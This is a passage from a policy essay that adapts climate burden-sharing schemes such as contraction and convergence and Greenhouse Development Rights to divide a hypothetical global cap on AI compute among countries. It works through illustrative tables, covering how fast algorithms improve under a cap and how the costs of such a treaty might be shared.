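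*The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule would push countries under the quotas towards openly available models, with China as the most prolific contributor. It named Malaysia, which was on course to become the third-largest data centre country by 2026, among the economies the rule would hurt.

The Trump administration never enforced the quotas. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, found the rule still legally in effect on 12 May 2026. The government removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

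The rule that replaced it requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that the chips will end up in China. Many American buyers are exempt. The new rule does not depend on population either, although Indonesia has almost fifty times as many people as Singapore.

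## Moving from today's shares to equal shares by a set date

A country that had to cut its compute by 97 percent at once would probably not sign the treaty. Contraction and convergence, a scheme Aubrey Meyer's Global Commons Institute devised in the early 1990s, moves countries to the same equal shares gradually while the global total shrinks.

*Contraction & Convergence* (Meyer, 2001) quotes the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a British advisory body that argued for a gradual path in 2000. The Commission argued that immediate equal shares would have forced rich countries into cuts that seriously damaged their economies, and entitled poor countries to burn much more fuel than they could perhaps afford. The same would be true of compute, since a country without reliable electricity can't use a large allowance in its first year.

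### The formula

*Convergence formula*, the help page of an interactive emissions calculator, sets out the arithmetic. In its simplest version, a country closes an equal part of the gap each year:

next year's share = this year's share + (population share − this year's share) ÷ years left until convergence

allowance = cap × share

In the 100-unit example, the United States starts with a 72 percent share and has 4.2 percent of the world's people, a gap of 67.8 percentage points. With ten years left, its share falls by a tenth of that gap, or about 6.8 points, to 65.2 percent. The next year it falls by a ninth of the remaining 61.0 points, which is also about 6.8, so the share declines in a straight line. The table assumes that the cap falls by 5 units a year. All the allowances are illustrative and rounded.

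| Year | Cap | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 72.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 95 | 62.0 | 10.2 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 90 | 52.6 | 10.3 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 85 | 43.9 | 10.3 | 30.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 35.9 | 10.3 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 75 | 28.6 | 10.2 | 36.2 |
| 6 | 70 | 21.9 | 10.0 | 38.1 |
| 7 | 65 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 60 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 39.9 |
| 9 | 55 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 39.3 |

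China's allowance barely changes, because its growing share roughly offsets the shrinking cap. The United States gives up 10 units in the first year, which is 14 percent of its use. In the last year it gives up only 4 units, but that is 65 percent of what it has left.

### The date, the curve and the population year

Negotiators would have to agree on the path of the cap, the convergence date and which year's population figures to use. The date is "the main equity lever", according to *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from the climate change review that the economist Ross Garnaut led for Australia's governments in 2008. A late date favours countries that start above the average. The next table adds up each country's allowances over years 1 to 10, with the same cap throughout.

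| Convergence date | United States | China | Rest of the world | US share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 30 | 125 | 570 | 4% |
| After 5 years | 152 | 112 | 461 | 21% |
| After 10 years | 280 | 98 | 347 | 39% |
| After 20 years | 401 | 85 | 239 | 55% |

Moving the date for equal shares from year 5 to year 20 gives the United States about 250 more units over the decade, which is five times the world's allowance in year 10.

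The shape of the path can matter as much as the date. The emissions calculator also offers a curved version, in which shares move slowly at first and quickly near the end. With its default setting and a ten-year date, the United States would still have about 51 units in year 5, compared with 41 on a straight line to a date twenty years away. A government could therefore agree to an early date in public and recover most of what it conceded by having a curved path written into the technical annex.

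Meyer's scheme also lets negotiators freeze the population figures in a chosen year. Baer and Athanasiou (2007), in *Frameworks & Proposals*, object that this disadvantages poor countries, whose populations tend to grow faster. Suppose one country's population grows by 0.5 percent a year and another's by 2.5 percent. If the figures were frozen at the start of a ten-year transition, the slower-growing country would end up with about 22 percent more compute per person than the other.

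### Support for the scheme

Contraction and convergence attracted more official support than most schemes of its kind. India promoted it. The Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence* collects endorsements from people including Garnaut, Angela Merkel and a former head of the UN climate secretariat. In 2009 Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's official climate committee, told members of parliament that the scheme was the core of the country's climate law.

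These endorsements deserve somewhat less weight because the institute collected them for its own campaign. Baer and Athanasiou found little support for the scheme outside Britain by 2007. They had once supported it themselves, but later helped create a rival, Greenhouse Development Rights. No climate treaty has adopted the scheme.

It did influence national targets. The Royal Commission used it, with 2050 as the convergence date, to calculate that Britain should cut its emissions by almost 60 percent by then. Meyer complained that Prime Minister Tony Blair later quoted the 60 percent figure without the global agreement it assumed. A government could likewise adopt its own line of the compute table while other countries ignored theirs.

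The Global Commons Institute defends the scheme mainly for its simplicity, which protects it from demands for special treatment. The institute accepts that treating unequal countries alike is somewhat unfair to the poor, but considers this acceptable for a rule that leads to equality.

The strongest practical argument for a gradual path is that it lets owners use what they have already built. A coal-fired power station can run for forty years or more, so a transition from 2000 to 2050 gave most owners time to recover their investment. Companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years, so by the same reasoning they need a transition of about that length, and ten years is generous. But even then, if global capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, and American owners would have to switch off nearly new chips in year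 1.

### Starting from present use

Because the scheme begins as pure grandfathering, a ten-year date gives the United States 280 units over the decade, nine times what equal shares would have given it (see the table of totals). The *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) from Australia's Climate Change Authority shows the same effect for carbon. With convergence in 2050, Australia would have received about 1.2 percent of the world's remaining emissions from 2013, with only about 0.3 percent of the world's people.

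Baer and Athanasiou point out that it is inconsistent to let high emitters stay above the equal share for a while to ease their transition without letting low emitters go above it later. In the 100-unit example, the rest of the world gets 223 fewer units over the decade than it would with equal shares from the start. To recover those units under a cap of 50, it would need the entire cap for almost 21 years. No plausible treaty would give it that, so the loss would be permanent in practice.

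The formula also leaves out what countries used before year 0. Rajendra Pachauri, then chairman of the IPCC, suggested that faster convergence could meet the demand for historical responsibility. It can do so only in part, because even immediate convergence gives the United States its full equal share of 4.2 percent. To go further, negotiators would have to backdate the convergence year, so that past use above the equal share counted against later allowances.

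Delay makes the problem worse. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) examines national paths that start at present emissions. Analysts start each updated path from the latest figures, so a country that failed to cut gets a higher starting point and its target looks less inadequate. Suppose the United States ignored its allowances for three years and kept 72 percent of the world's compute. If negotiators then drew a new ten-year path from actual use, it would start at 72 percent again, instead of the 52 percent the original path allowed by then.

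A compute treaty would create the same incentive before it began. Each extra percentage point of starting share would add about 3.7 units to a country's allowance over the decade, more than the entire American allowance in year 10. Governments that expected a treaty would want their companies to buy chips quickly. Negotiators could remove this incentive by basing starting shares on a year that had already passed.

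Robiou du Pont and colleagues would instead start every country at its fair level immediately. One utilitarian argument for limited grandfathering is that sudden cuts at home are very costly, but they reply that a rich country can pay for cuts abroad. For compute, this reply works only if countries may trade their allowances.

### Delaying the duties of poorer countries

*Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) keeps the end point but changes when each country starts. Industrialised countries begin to converge immediately. A developing country begins only when its emissions per person reach a threshold, such as the world average, and then has the same number of years to converge (forty in the paper's example). Until then it has no binding limit. It also receives no surplus allowances, so the proposal avoids the large transfers of permits that made rich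 countries wary of Meyer's version.

Garnaut's review proposed another way to give poorer countries more room. The allowances of fast-growing ones would rise at half the rate of their economic growth, and rich countries would cut theirs faster to compensate. The Climate Change Authority calculated that this would reduce Australia's budget by about 20 percent compared with the simple formula.

The delay works for carbon because emissions usually grow by a few percent a year, so a poor country may stay below the threshold for decades. Compute grows much faster. In the 100-unit example, China uses a little under 0.6 units for each 1 percent of the world's population, compared with a world average of 1. If Chinese use grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach that average in about five months. At the same rate, the rest of the world, taken as one group, would take about fourteen months.

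By then the rest of the world would be using about 74 units, China about 16 and the United States, on its ten-year path, about 60. The total of about 150 units would exceed the cap of 94. Shortages of chips and electricity would probably prevent growth that fast in most countries. Even so, a version for compute would have to limit how quickly exempt countries could increase their use, which would effectively end their exemption.

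### A cap that algorithms outgrow

Halving a carbon cap halves the carbon dioxide the world adds each year, but halving a compute cap over ten years may only slow the growth of AI capability, because better algorithms get more from each FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with the hardware behind the largest training runs accounting for about fourfold. A flat cap would stop the growth in hardware but not the growth from other sources, such as better algorithms.

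The table applies different rates of algorithmic progress to the illustrative cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, and the upper figure matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The bottom row counts only progress that doesn't depend on larger training runs, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts at about 9 percent a year between 2012 and 2023.

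| Annual gain in efficiency | Effective compute in year 10, in today's units, if the cap falls to 50 | Cap in year 5 that would hold effective compute at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 3 billion | 0.013 |
| Threefold | 3 million | 0.4 |
| Twofold | 51,000 | 3.1 |
| 9 percent | about 120 | about 65 |

At the sixfold rate, a FLOP cap would have to fall to a sixth of its level every year to keep effective compute constant. The world's total would drop from 17.1 million H100-equivalents to 475,000 after two years, 2,200 after five, and less than a third of one chip after ten. No government would plan for cuts that deep, and progress would surely slow long before the tenth year.

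Contraction this fast can also reduce poor countries' allowances during the transition, whereas in the carbon version they rise. If the cap fell sixfold in year 1, the rest of the world's share would grow from 18 to 24 percent, but its allowance would fall from 18 units to 4. Those 4 units would do the work of 24 today if the rest of the world had the newest algorithms. Otherwise, it would have lost more than three-quarters of its compute, even though the scheme is meant to increase it.

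Baer and Athanasiou note that a carbon path has to extend far enough into the future for countries to plan. Uncertainty about algorithms makes it very hard to set such a path for compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead let its technical body monitor medium-sized training runs for signs of algorithmic progress and adjust the limits. Under contraction and convergence, a similar body could set the cap each year while the shares followed the agreed formula. A country would then know its percentage in advance but not how many chips it could run, which a company needs to know when planning a data centre.

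### Whether a cap would slow algorithmic progress

The gap between 3 billion and 120 units depends largely on whether algorithms would keep improving under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that they would improve more slowly. An earlier estimate found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual innovations removed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

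Much of the difference came from innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 percent of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. If such gains appear mainly because companies keep spending more on compute, a cap would stop many of them.

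This supports the reply that a capped world would slow the effect, though the 9 percent figure is probably too low as a forecast. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models are extrapolations. A cap would also leave the world with enormous amounts of compute, which somebody could still use to discover another advance like the Transformer. That discovery would bring gains at today's scale, without larger training runs.

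Discoveries can also take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have made about half of them. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could do in eleven hours. Barnett counts only the published experiments, so the actual compute used was higher, but researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

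A cap of 50 units is far looser than the limits Barnett tested. Even the 2.1 units left to the United States in year 10 equal about 360,000 H100-equivalents. In his 2026 paper, Barnett argues that governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. He suggests regular interviews with researchers, who are still few enough to track, but warns that this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

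### A lead that may outlast the transition

Countries that emitted heavily in the past became richer, but their old emissions don't make each new tonne more productive. South Korea and China industrialised late and still caught up quickly, partly by using technology that others had developed. AI may be different because a good model helps to build a better one.

Faster training code makes a compute allowance go further, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI models are getting better at producing it. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. Anthropic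 cautions that real training runs speed up by far less than the test code.

Contraction and convergence gives the leader most of its compute early, when this advantage has the longest time to grow. In the ten-year example, the United States has more compute than China until year 8. Suppose American algorithms improved sixfold a year over those eight years and Chinese algorithms fivefold, because American researchers had more compute and better models. American algorithms would end up 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times as efficient as Chinese ones. If they kept that advantage until year 10, the American allowance of 2.1 units would be equivalent to about 9 units with Chinese algorithms, and China would have 8.6. The two countries would be about level in effective compute, although China has four times as many people and the treaty promised equal shares per person.

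After that, China's larger allowance would let it catch up if algorithmic progress depended mostly on compute, but the lead could persist or widen if progress depended mostly on the quality of the models already doing the research. Anthropic expects compute, or the discovery of new efficiencies, to set the pace if AI fully takes over its own development, which supports the view that a shrinking allowance would slow the leader. Until then, work that people still do, such as reviewing code, also limits progress. Copying would narrow the gap too, since algorithms leak and researchers change jobs.

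The leading country could also withdraw early. By the end of year 5, the United States would have received 80 percent of its ten-year total, while the rest of the world would have received 43 percent of its own. All the hardest American cuts would be still to come. If the United States withdrew then, it would keep whatever its companies had learned, and Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

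A shorter transition would reduce this danger but be more disruptive for people who rely on AI services. Negotiators could limit both problems by setting different dates for different uses. Shares of research compute might converge within two or three years, because research is what extends a country's lead, while shares of compute for serving customers could take ten. Auditors would need to be able to tell the two uses apart, and the country with the most to lose from the early date would have the strongest reason to disguise research as customer service.

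## Sharing the burden by wealth and past use

Greenhouse Development Rights (GDRs) is based on how rich a country is and how much it emitted before the scheme began, neither of which contraction and convergence considers. Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou came to think it was too late for equal shares, because so little of the carbon budget was left that an equal share would not let poor countries grow out of poverty. *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, which they published with colleagues in 2008, proposed dividing the work of cutting emissions instead of the right to emit.

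### The responsibility and capacity index

The calculation starts from a development threshold, an income below which a person owes nothing. Baer and colleagues put it at $7,500 a year, adjusted for local prices, or about $20 a day. That is 25 percent above $16 a day, the income at which the economist Lant Pritchett estimated that people typically reach basic standards such as finishing primary school. The roughly 70 percent of the world's people below the threshold had caused only about 15 percent of cumulative emissions.

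A country's capacity is the sum of each person's income above the threshold. The report uses two imaginary countries, Fairland and Unfairland, to show why counting person by person matters. Each has a million people and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns $5,000, which is below the $7,500 threshold, so its capacity is zero. In Unfairland, 99 percent of people earn $1,000 and the other 10,000 earn $401,000 each. Their income above the threshold comes to 10,000 × ($401,000 − $7,500), or about $3.9 billion, which is nearly four-fifths of the country's total income. A formula based on average income would treat the two countries alike, so the low incomes of most people in Unfairland would mask the high incomes of its rich.

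Responsibility is the carbon dioxide a country has emitted from fossil fuels since 1990, minus the part that comes from consumption below the threshold. To estimate that part, Baer and colleagues assumed that emissions within a country rise in proportion to income. They then combined the two measures, each as a percentage of the world total, in a responsibility and capacity index (RCI):

RCI = *a* × responsibility + *b* × capacity

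The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, and the report sets both at 0.5. For the United States in 2010, this gives 0.5 × 36.4 + 0.5 × 29.7, or 33.1 percent of the global burden. The Greenhouse Development Rights project credits the basic idea to Kirk Smith, who published a similar index with two colleagues in 1993.

| | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | RCI, 2010 | RCI, 2020 | RCI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
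| United States | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.1% | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| European Union | 28.8% | 22.6% | 25.7% | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| China | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| India | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Least developed countries | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All these figures are projections from 2008. China's share nearly triples in twenty years because economic growth lifts so many of its people over the threshold. UN climate agreements had sorted countries into fixed lists and set binding targets only for the industrialised ones. Under the index, every country owes something because every country has some rich people, as Baer pointed out in an essay that Greenhouse Development Rights (2012) summarises.

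Two people with the same income can owe different amounts. Suppose climate policy cost 1 percent of world income in 2020 and governments passed the bill on to individuals by the same formula. An American earning $30,000 would owe $395 and a Swede earning the same would owe $177, because Americans had emitted much more for each dollar they earned.

### From a burden to an allowance

The index says what percentage of the global cut a country must make. Turning that into an allowance takes one more step:

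allowance = expected use − RCI × required global cut

Expected use is what the country would emit without a climate treaty. Baer and colleagues first subtracted savings that pay for themselves, counting all of these for industrialised countries and half for the others. They expected the United States to emit about 1,640 million tonnes of carbon in 2020. The world had to cut about 3,700 million tonnes, and the American share was about 1,080 million, which left an allowance of roughly 560 million.

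By 2030 the American allowance would have been negative. A country with a negative allowance owes a cut larger than all its own emissions, so it has to pay for cuts elsewhere however much it cuts at home. The scheme is designed this way so that rich countries finance clean energy in poor ones. The Civil Society Equity Review's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025), which uses a successor to the index to judge national pledges, puts the fair American cut in 2035 at 29 to 38 tonnes per person, compared with current emissions of about 17 tonnes per person.

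India's position was the opposite. Its share of the 2020 cut was only about 45 million tonnes, and it received credit for growth that was only forecast. It could keep building power stations for some years, and other countries would pay for most of the cuts made on its territory.

### The same formula for compute

For AI, past compute replaces past emissions, and capacity is defined as before. The figures in the 100-unit example can be used for both past and present use, because the estimate behind them counts the chips that have reached each country since 2022. Excluding the compute of people below the threshold would change almost nothing, because they use so little.

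The United States then has 72 percent of the responsibility and, on the 2010 figures, 29.7 percent of the capacity, so its index is 50.9. Total use must fall by 50 units, from 100 to the cap of 50. The American share of that cut is 25.4 units, which leaves the country with 46.6. All allowances are illustrative.

| | Present and past use | Capacity | RCI | Allowance | Grandfathered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
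| United States | 72 | 29.7% | 50.9% | 46.6 | 36 |
| China | 10 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.1 | 5 |
| Rest of the world | 18 | 64.5% | 41.2% | −2.6 | 9 |
| World | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 50 |

The United States gets 93 percent of the budget. That is 10.6 units more than it would get if every country halved its use, a rule not designed to be fair. Even if the rest of the world switched off all its chips, it would still have to pay someone in the United States or China to switch off another 2.6 units.

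The capacity figures are old, but newer ones barely change the result. With the report's projections for 2020, which give the United States 26.4 percent of the world's capacity and China 10 percent, the allowances come to 47.4, 5.0 and −2.4. Those projections have held up fairly well. The per-person cuts that the Civil Society Equity Review calculates for 2035 imply that the United States would carry between about a quarter and a little over a third of the global burden, and China 10 to 15 percent. Better data could change the result only so much, because even if Americans had all the world's income above the threshold, the United States would still get 29 of the 50 units.

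### Why the leader comes out ahead

A country does better under this scheme than under grandfathering when its share of the burden is smaller than its share of use. In 2008 the United States produced just under a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide and would have carried a third of the burden, so it would have done worse. In AI it would do better, because it has 72 percent of the use and would carry 51 percent of the burden. Its share of the burden is smaller here because the index averages income and compute, and the American lead in income is far smaller than the lead in compute.

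The exemption still spares poor people from the cut, but they have no compute to cut. A country with no AI chips and nobody above the threshold starts at zero and has nothing subtracted, so its allocation is zero. For carbon, the same exemption was very valuable to India because everyone expected Indian emissions to grow.

Most of the negative allowance would fall on rich countries with few chips. Suppose the European Union used 5 of the 18 units in the last group. With 28.8 percent of the world's capacity, it would have an index of 16.9 and have to cut about 8.5 units, so its allowance would be −3.5. European taxpayers would pay American companies to turn off data centres. The least developed countries, with 0.1 percent of the world's capacity, would have to cut about 0.03 units between them. That burden is tiny, but it is strange for a scheme with "development rights" in its name to place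 any on them.

### The weights and the threshold

Baer and colleagues admit that other weights are defensible, and the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator* lets anyone choose the weights, the start date and how steeply obligations rise with income. A campaigner who wanted to be harder on the United States might try changing the weights, and the table shows the effect of doing so.

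| How the burden is worked out | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use only | 36.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Past use and capacity, equal weights | 46.6 | 6.1 | −2.6 |
| Capacity only | 57.2 | 7.1 | −14.3 |
| Past use multiplied by capacity | 23.7 | 9.7 | 16.6 |

If only past use counts, each country's cut is proportional to what it uses, so the allowances are the same as under grandfathering. Any weight on capacity moves compute to the United States. If only capacity counts, the American allowance is larger than the cap for the whole world. The American allowance is at least 36 units under every setting of *a* and *b*.

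The last row uses a different formula. The Center for Global Development's *Climate Finance Fair Shares Revisited*, from a think tank in Washington, notes that the RCI takes a simple average of the two shares, and multiplies them instead. In its basic form, a country's burden is proportional to

past emissions per person × income per person × population

Averaging the scores for wealth and past pollution can assign a large share of the burden to a rich country that has polluted little, while multiplying them assigns a large share only to countries that score highly on both. For climate finance, multiplying is harder on the United States, which would bear at least 40 percent of the total according to the Center for Global Development's *Who Should Pay?*. For compute, with capacity used in place of income, the American share of the burden rises to 97 percent. The United States would keep 23.7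 units, and the other two groups would keep nearly everything they have now.

That is a much more sensible outcome, though 97 percent is a little too high because the calculation treats the rest of the world as one country with average wealth and use. If Europe were counted separately, it would owe more and the United States somewhat less. The rule also gives poor countries no more than they already have, which is close to nothing for most of them.

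The threshold is also disputed. The first edition of the GDRs report, in 2007, set it at $9,000. The second edition, a year later, lowered it, changed the formula for combining the two measures and used new World Bank income data. China's share of the burden fell from 7 percent to 5.5 percent, though the two figures were for different years. Counting high incomes more heavily also shifts the burden. The Civil Society Equity Review puts the United Arab Emirates' fair cut in 2035 at 24 tonnes per person on the gentler of its two settings and 35 on the stricter one, which also counts emissions from 1850 instead of 1950.

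With so many settings to choose from, a government could probably find one that it liked. EcoEquity's *National Fair Shares* (2014) replies that the values negotiators choose apply to every country, so no country can adjust the formula for itself alone. That is a fair answer for carbon. For compute, the threshold hardly matters, because it affects only the capacity figures, and even the most extreme of these leave the United States with 29 units.

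### Crediting poor countries with future growth

The perverse result comes from setting expected use equal to present use, so one repair is to forecast higher use for poor countries. The carbon version did this with ordinary forecasts, but an ordinary forecast for compute makes the result worse. If every country's use grew 3.3-fold in a year, in line with recent growth in capacity, the world would reach 330 units and would have to cut 280 to meet the cap of 50. The United States would then get 95 units, almost twice the cap, and the rest of the world would get −56.

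The credit would therefore have to be a deliberate gift. Governments could agree, for example, to treat every country as if it used at least a certain amount per person. The next table compares three such minimums, measured in units per 1 percent of world population. The present world average is 1.

| Minimum expected use | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 6.1 | −2.6 |
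| 0.5 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| 2 | −36.6 | 17.5 | 69.1 |

The American allowance changes by more than 80 units between the top and bottom rows, although the index is the same in every row. The negotiators who set the minimum would therefore decide nearly the whole allocation, and the formula for responsibility and capacity would matter little. The middle rows look reasonable. A minimum of 0.5 almost reproduces grandfathering, and a minimum of 1 comes fairly close to equal shares per person. But anyone who could get the United States to accept a minimum of 1 could probably get it to accept something like equal shares directly, which would be simpler.

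The repair also rewards exaggeration. If China persuaded the others to add one unit to its expected use, the required global cut would also grow by one unit. China would bear only 7.9 percent of that increase, so it would gain 0.92 units at the other countries' expense. A country with a lower index would keep even more of what it claimed. Baer and colleagues, who foresaw this problem for carbon, call baselines "impossible to accurately forecast" and expect a lot of gaming. But they argue that governments already compare any proposal with what they would otherwise have done, and that it is better to have those assumptions in the open. That argument is persuasive when the disputed growth is a few percent a year. With compute, two honest forecasters who disagree by a single year about when a country will build its data centres can differ by a factor of three in the use they expect.

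### Whether past training is a wrong

Half of the index depends on the idea that past use creates a debt. For carbon, Baer and colleagues say the debt exists because past emissions are doing harm and have used up room in the atmosphere that other people now need.

Neither of the climate arguments for counting past use against a country applies easily to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2024 is mostly still in the air, but a compute budget limits use in a given period, so the operations that a data centre in Virginia performed in 2024 don't reduce what Kenya may use in 2027. Nor has any training run yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the cap is meant to prevent. Developers did expose people to a risk without asking them, and on Hansson's view of risk that could be a wrong even if no harm followed. It gives people reason to complain and to demand a say next time. But if no harm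 followed, there is no damage to repair, so it is hard to say how much would be owed.

A better argument is that past training has lasting effects. It produced algorithms that get more capability out of every FLOP, so a cap that would have been safe in 2022 is too loose now. It also produced publicly downloadable models that nobody can withdraw. In that sense, earlier developers did use up some of the room under a global limit, but compute is a poor measure of how much each one used. A score based on compute would assign almost no responsibility to a small laboratory that published a dangerous technique, and a huge amount to a company that spent billions of chip-hours choosing which videos to show people. A full account would also have to credit laboratories for the safety research they published and the useful models they gave away.

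It seems fair to ask more of those who trained the most AI, even if they did nothing wrong, because they gained the most, in profits and in a lead that may last. But a measure of capacity already includes the profits once they become someone's income, so a measure of responsibility can add only the lead.

Blame matters more for the choice of start date. Baer and colleagues chose 1990 because the first IPCC report appeared that year, and governments could no longer claim they didn't know about the risk. They concede that an earlier date is defensible, since the chemist Svante Arrhenius described the warming effect in 1896 and advisers to President Johnson knew of the risk in the 1960s. AI also had early warnings, such as Alan Turing's suggestion in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. The closest equivalent to the IPCC report is probably the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023,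 in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

Countries' shares of past carbon emissions depend heavily on the year the count starts. From 1990 to 2019 China emitted 181 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and the United States 158 billion, according to the World Resources Institute's *Untangling the Finance Goal*. Over the whole industrial era the United States has emitted the most, about 24 percent of the total according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *Filling the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2025). Liu and Zhang (2024) warn in *The Start Matters* that a badly chosen starting year or indicator can confuse the debate about who is responsible.

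For compute, the date from which past use is counted hardly matters. If use has grown 3.3-fold a year, about 97 percent of all the AI compute ever used has been used since the Bletchley Declaration, so excusing earlier use on grounds of ignorance would remove only about 3 percent. The most recent year alone accounts for about 70 percent of the total, which means "historical" responsibility for compute mostly reflects what a country used in the past year. The years would begin to count more equally only once a cap had stopped the growth.

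### Using the index only to divide costs

The other repair is to leave allowances to some different rule and use the index just for sending out bills. A limit on AI would cost money. Somebody has to pay the inspectors, the safety research that might one day let the limit rise, and any compensation. The formula is then simply

payment = total cost × RCI

The calculation no longer includes expected use, which caused the perverse result. Baer and colleagues described this application themselves. They calculated that if the world needed a climate fund of $1 trillion in 2020, the United States would owe about $290 billion, the European Union $230 billion, China $100 billion and India $12 billion.

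Suppose an AI treaty cost $10 billion a year. Under the index from the 100-unit example, the United States would pay $5.1 billion, China $0.8 billion and everyone else $4.1 billion. The American share is about what 170,000 H100s cost when they were new, and that many chips would be a little over 1 percent of the country's present stock. The least developed countries, home to about a billion people, would pay around $5 million in all, so here the threshold works as its designers intended.

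Using up-to-date incomes affects countries' bills more than it affected their allowances. The UN funds its regular budget by a cruder measure of ability to pay. The United States pays 22 percent, the maximum for any member, and China pays about 20 percent. If capacity followed that scale, China's share of the $10 billion would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion, which would give Chinese negotiators good reason to prefer the 2010 figures.

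The index can divide a bill among countries but can't determine how large the bill should be. The Climate Equity Reference Project, which maintains the successor to the GDRs scheme, considers the index suitable for dividing the costs of adapting to climate change as well as emission cuts. But Climate Action Network's *Equity and Fair Shares* (2022) cautions that the simple arithmetic used for emissions does not easily extend to adaptation, or to losses that adaptation can't prevent. The Loss and Damage Collaboration therefore calculates each country's payment for two possible sizes of fund. With the larger fund, $400 billion a year, the American share would be 0.54 percent of US GDP. Payments for AI safety research would also need to be calculated for different possible budgets, since nobody knows whether $10 billion a year would be enough to make frontier AI safe, or far more than the available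 researchers could use.

Equal weights also don't suit every cost. Large data centres create the need for inspectors, so there is a good case for charging for inspection by compute alone, much as nuclear regulators charge reactor owners. The United States would then pay 72 percent of the inspection costs. Safety research protects everyone, including people in countries with no AI chips, so ability to pay deserves more weight in dividing its cost.

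Compensation is the item most likely to go wrong. If a treaty halved every country's use and paid owners for the chips they switched off, the United States would receive 72 percent of the money and contribute 50.9 percent. On a fund of $100 billion, the United States would gain about $21 billion, and the rest of the world, which started with far less compute, would lose $23 billion. A fund that divided its costs by this index would have to pay for something other than idle chips, such as harm from AI or access for people who have none.

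## When a country's share is too small to train a frontier model

Many countries would get too little to train a frontier model, whichever rule sets the allowances. Half the compute for a frontier training run produces a weaker model, which may be worth nothing to a government that needs one as good as its rivals'. Economists call such goods indivisible. Carbon allowances, by contrast, are useful even in small amounts, since half a tonne lets somebody drive a petrol car for about 3,000 kilometres.

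### The smallest share that is enough

Under equal per-capita shares, a country can train a frontier model alone only if

national population ÷ world population ≥ run size ÷ global budget

Suppose a frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, according to Kaplan. A yearly world budget of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover ten such runs, so a country would need a tenth of the world's people, or about 823 million. Only India and China have that many. The United States, with 4.2 percent, could do less than half a run. (These budgets are illustrative, like the cap of 50 units.)

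A budget of 10²⁸ FLOP lowers the requirement to 1 percent of the world's population, or about 82 million people. By the UN's figures, 19 countries are that large: India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia, Ethiopia, Mexico, Japan, Egypt, the Philippines, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam, Iran, Turkey and Germany. Germany qualifies by less than 2 million people and will probably fall below 1 percent within a few years, since its population is shrinking while the world's grows. The other 170 or so countries have about 31 percent of the world's people.

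Part of the budget would also be useless for frontier training. With a global budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, India's share would cover 1.8 frontier runs and China's 1.7. Each could finish one and no other country could finish any, so the world would do two frontier runs a year instead of the ten that the whole budget could cover. With 10²⁸ FLOP, it would do 61 instead of 100. A government that wanted less frontier training might welcome this, but lowering the cap would achieve the same result more openly.

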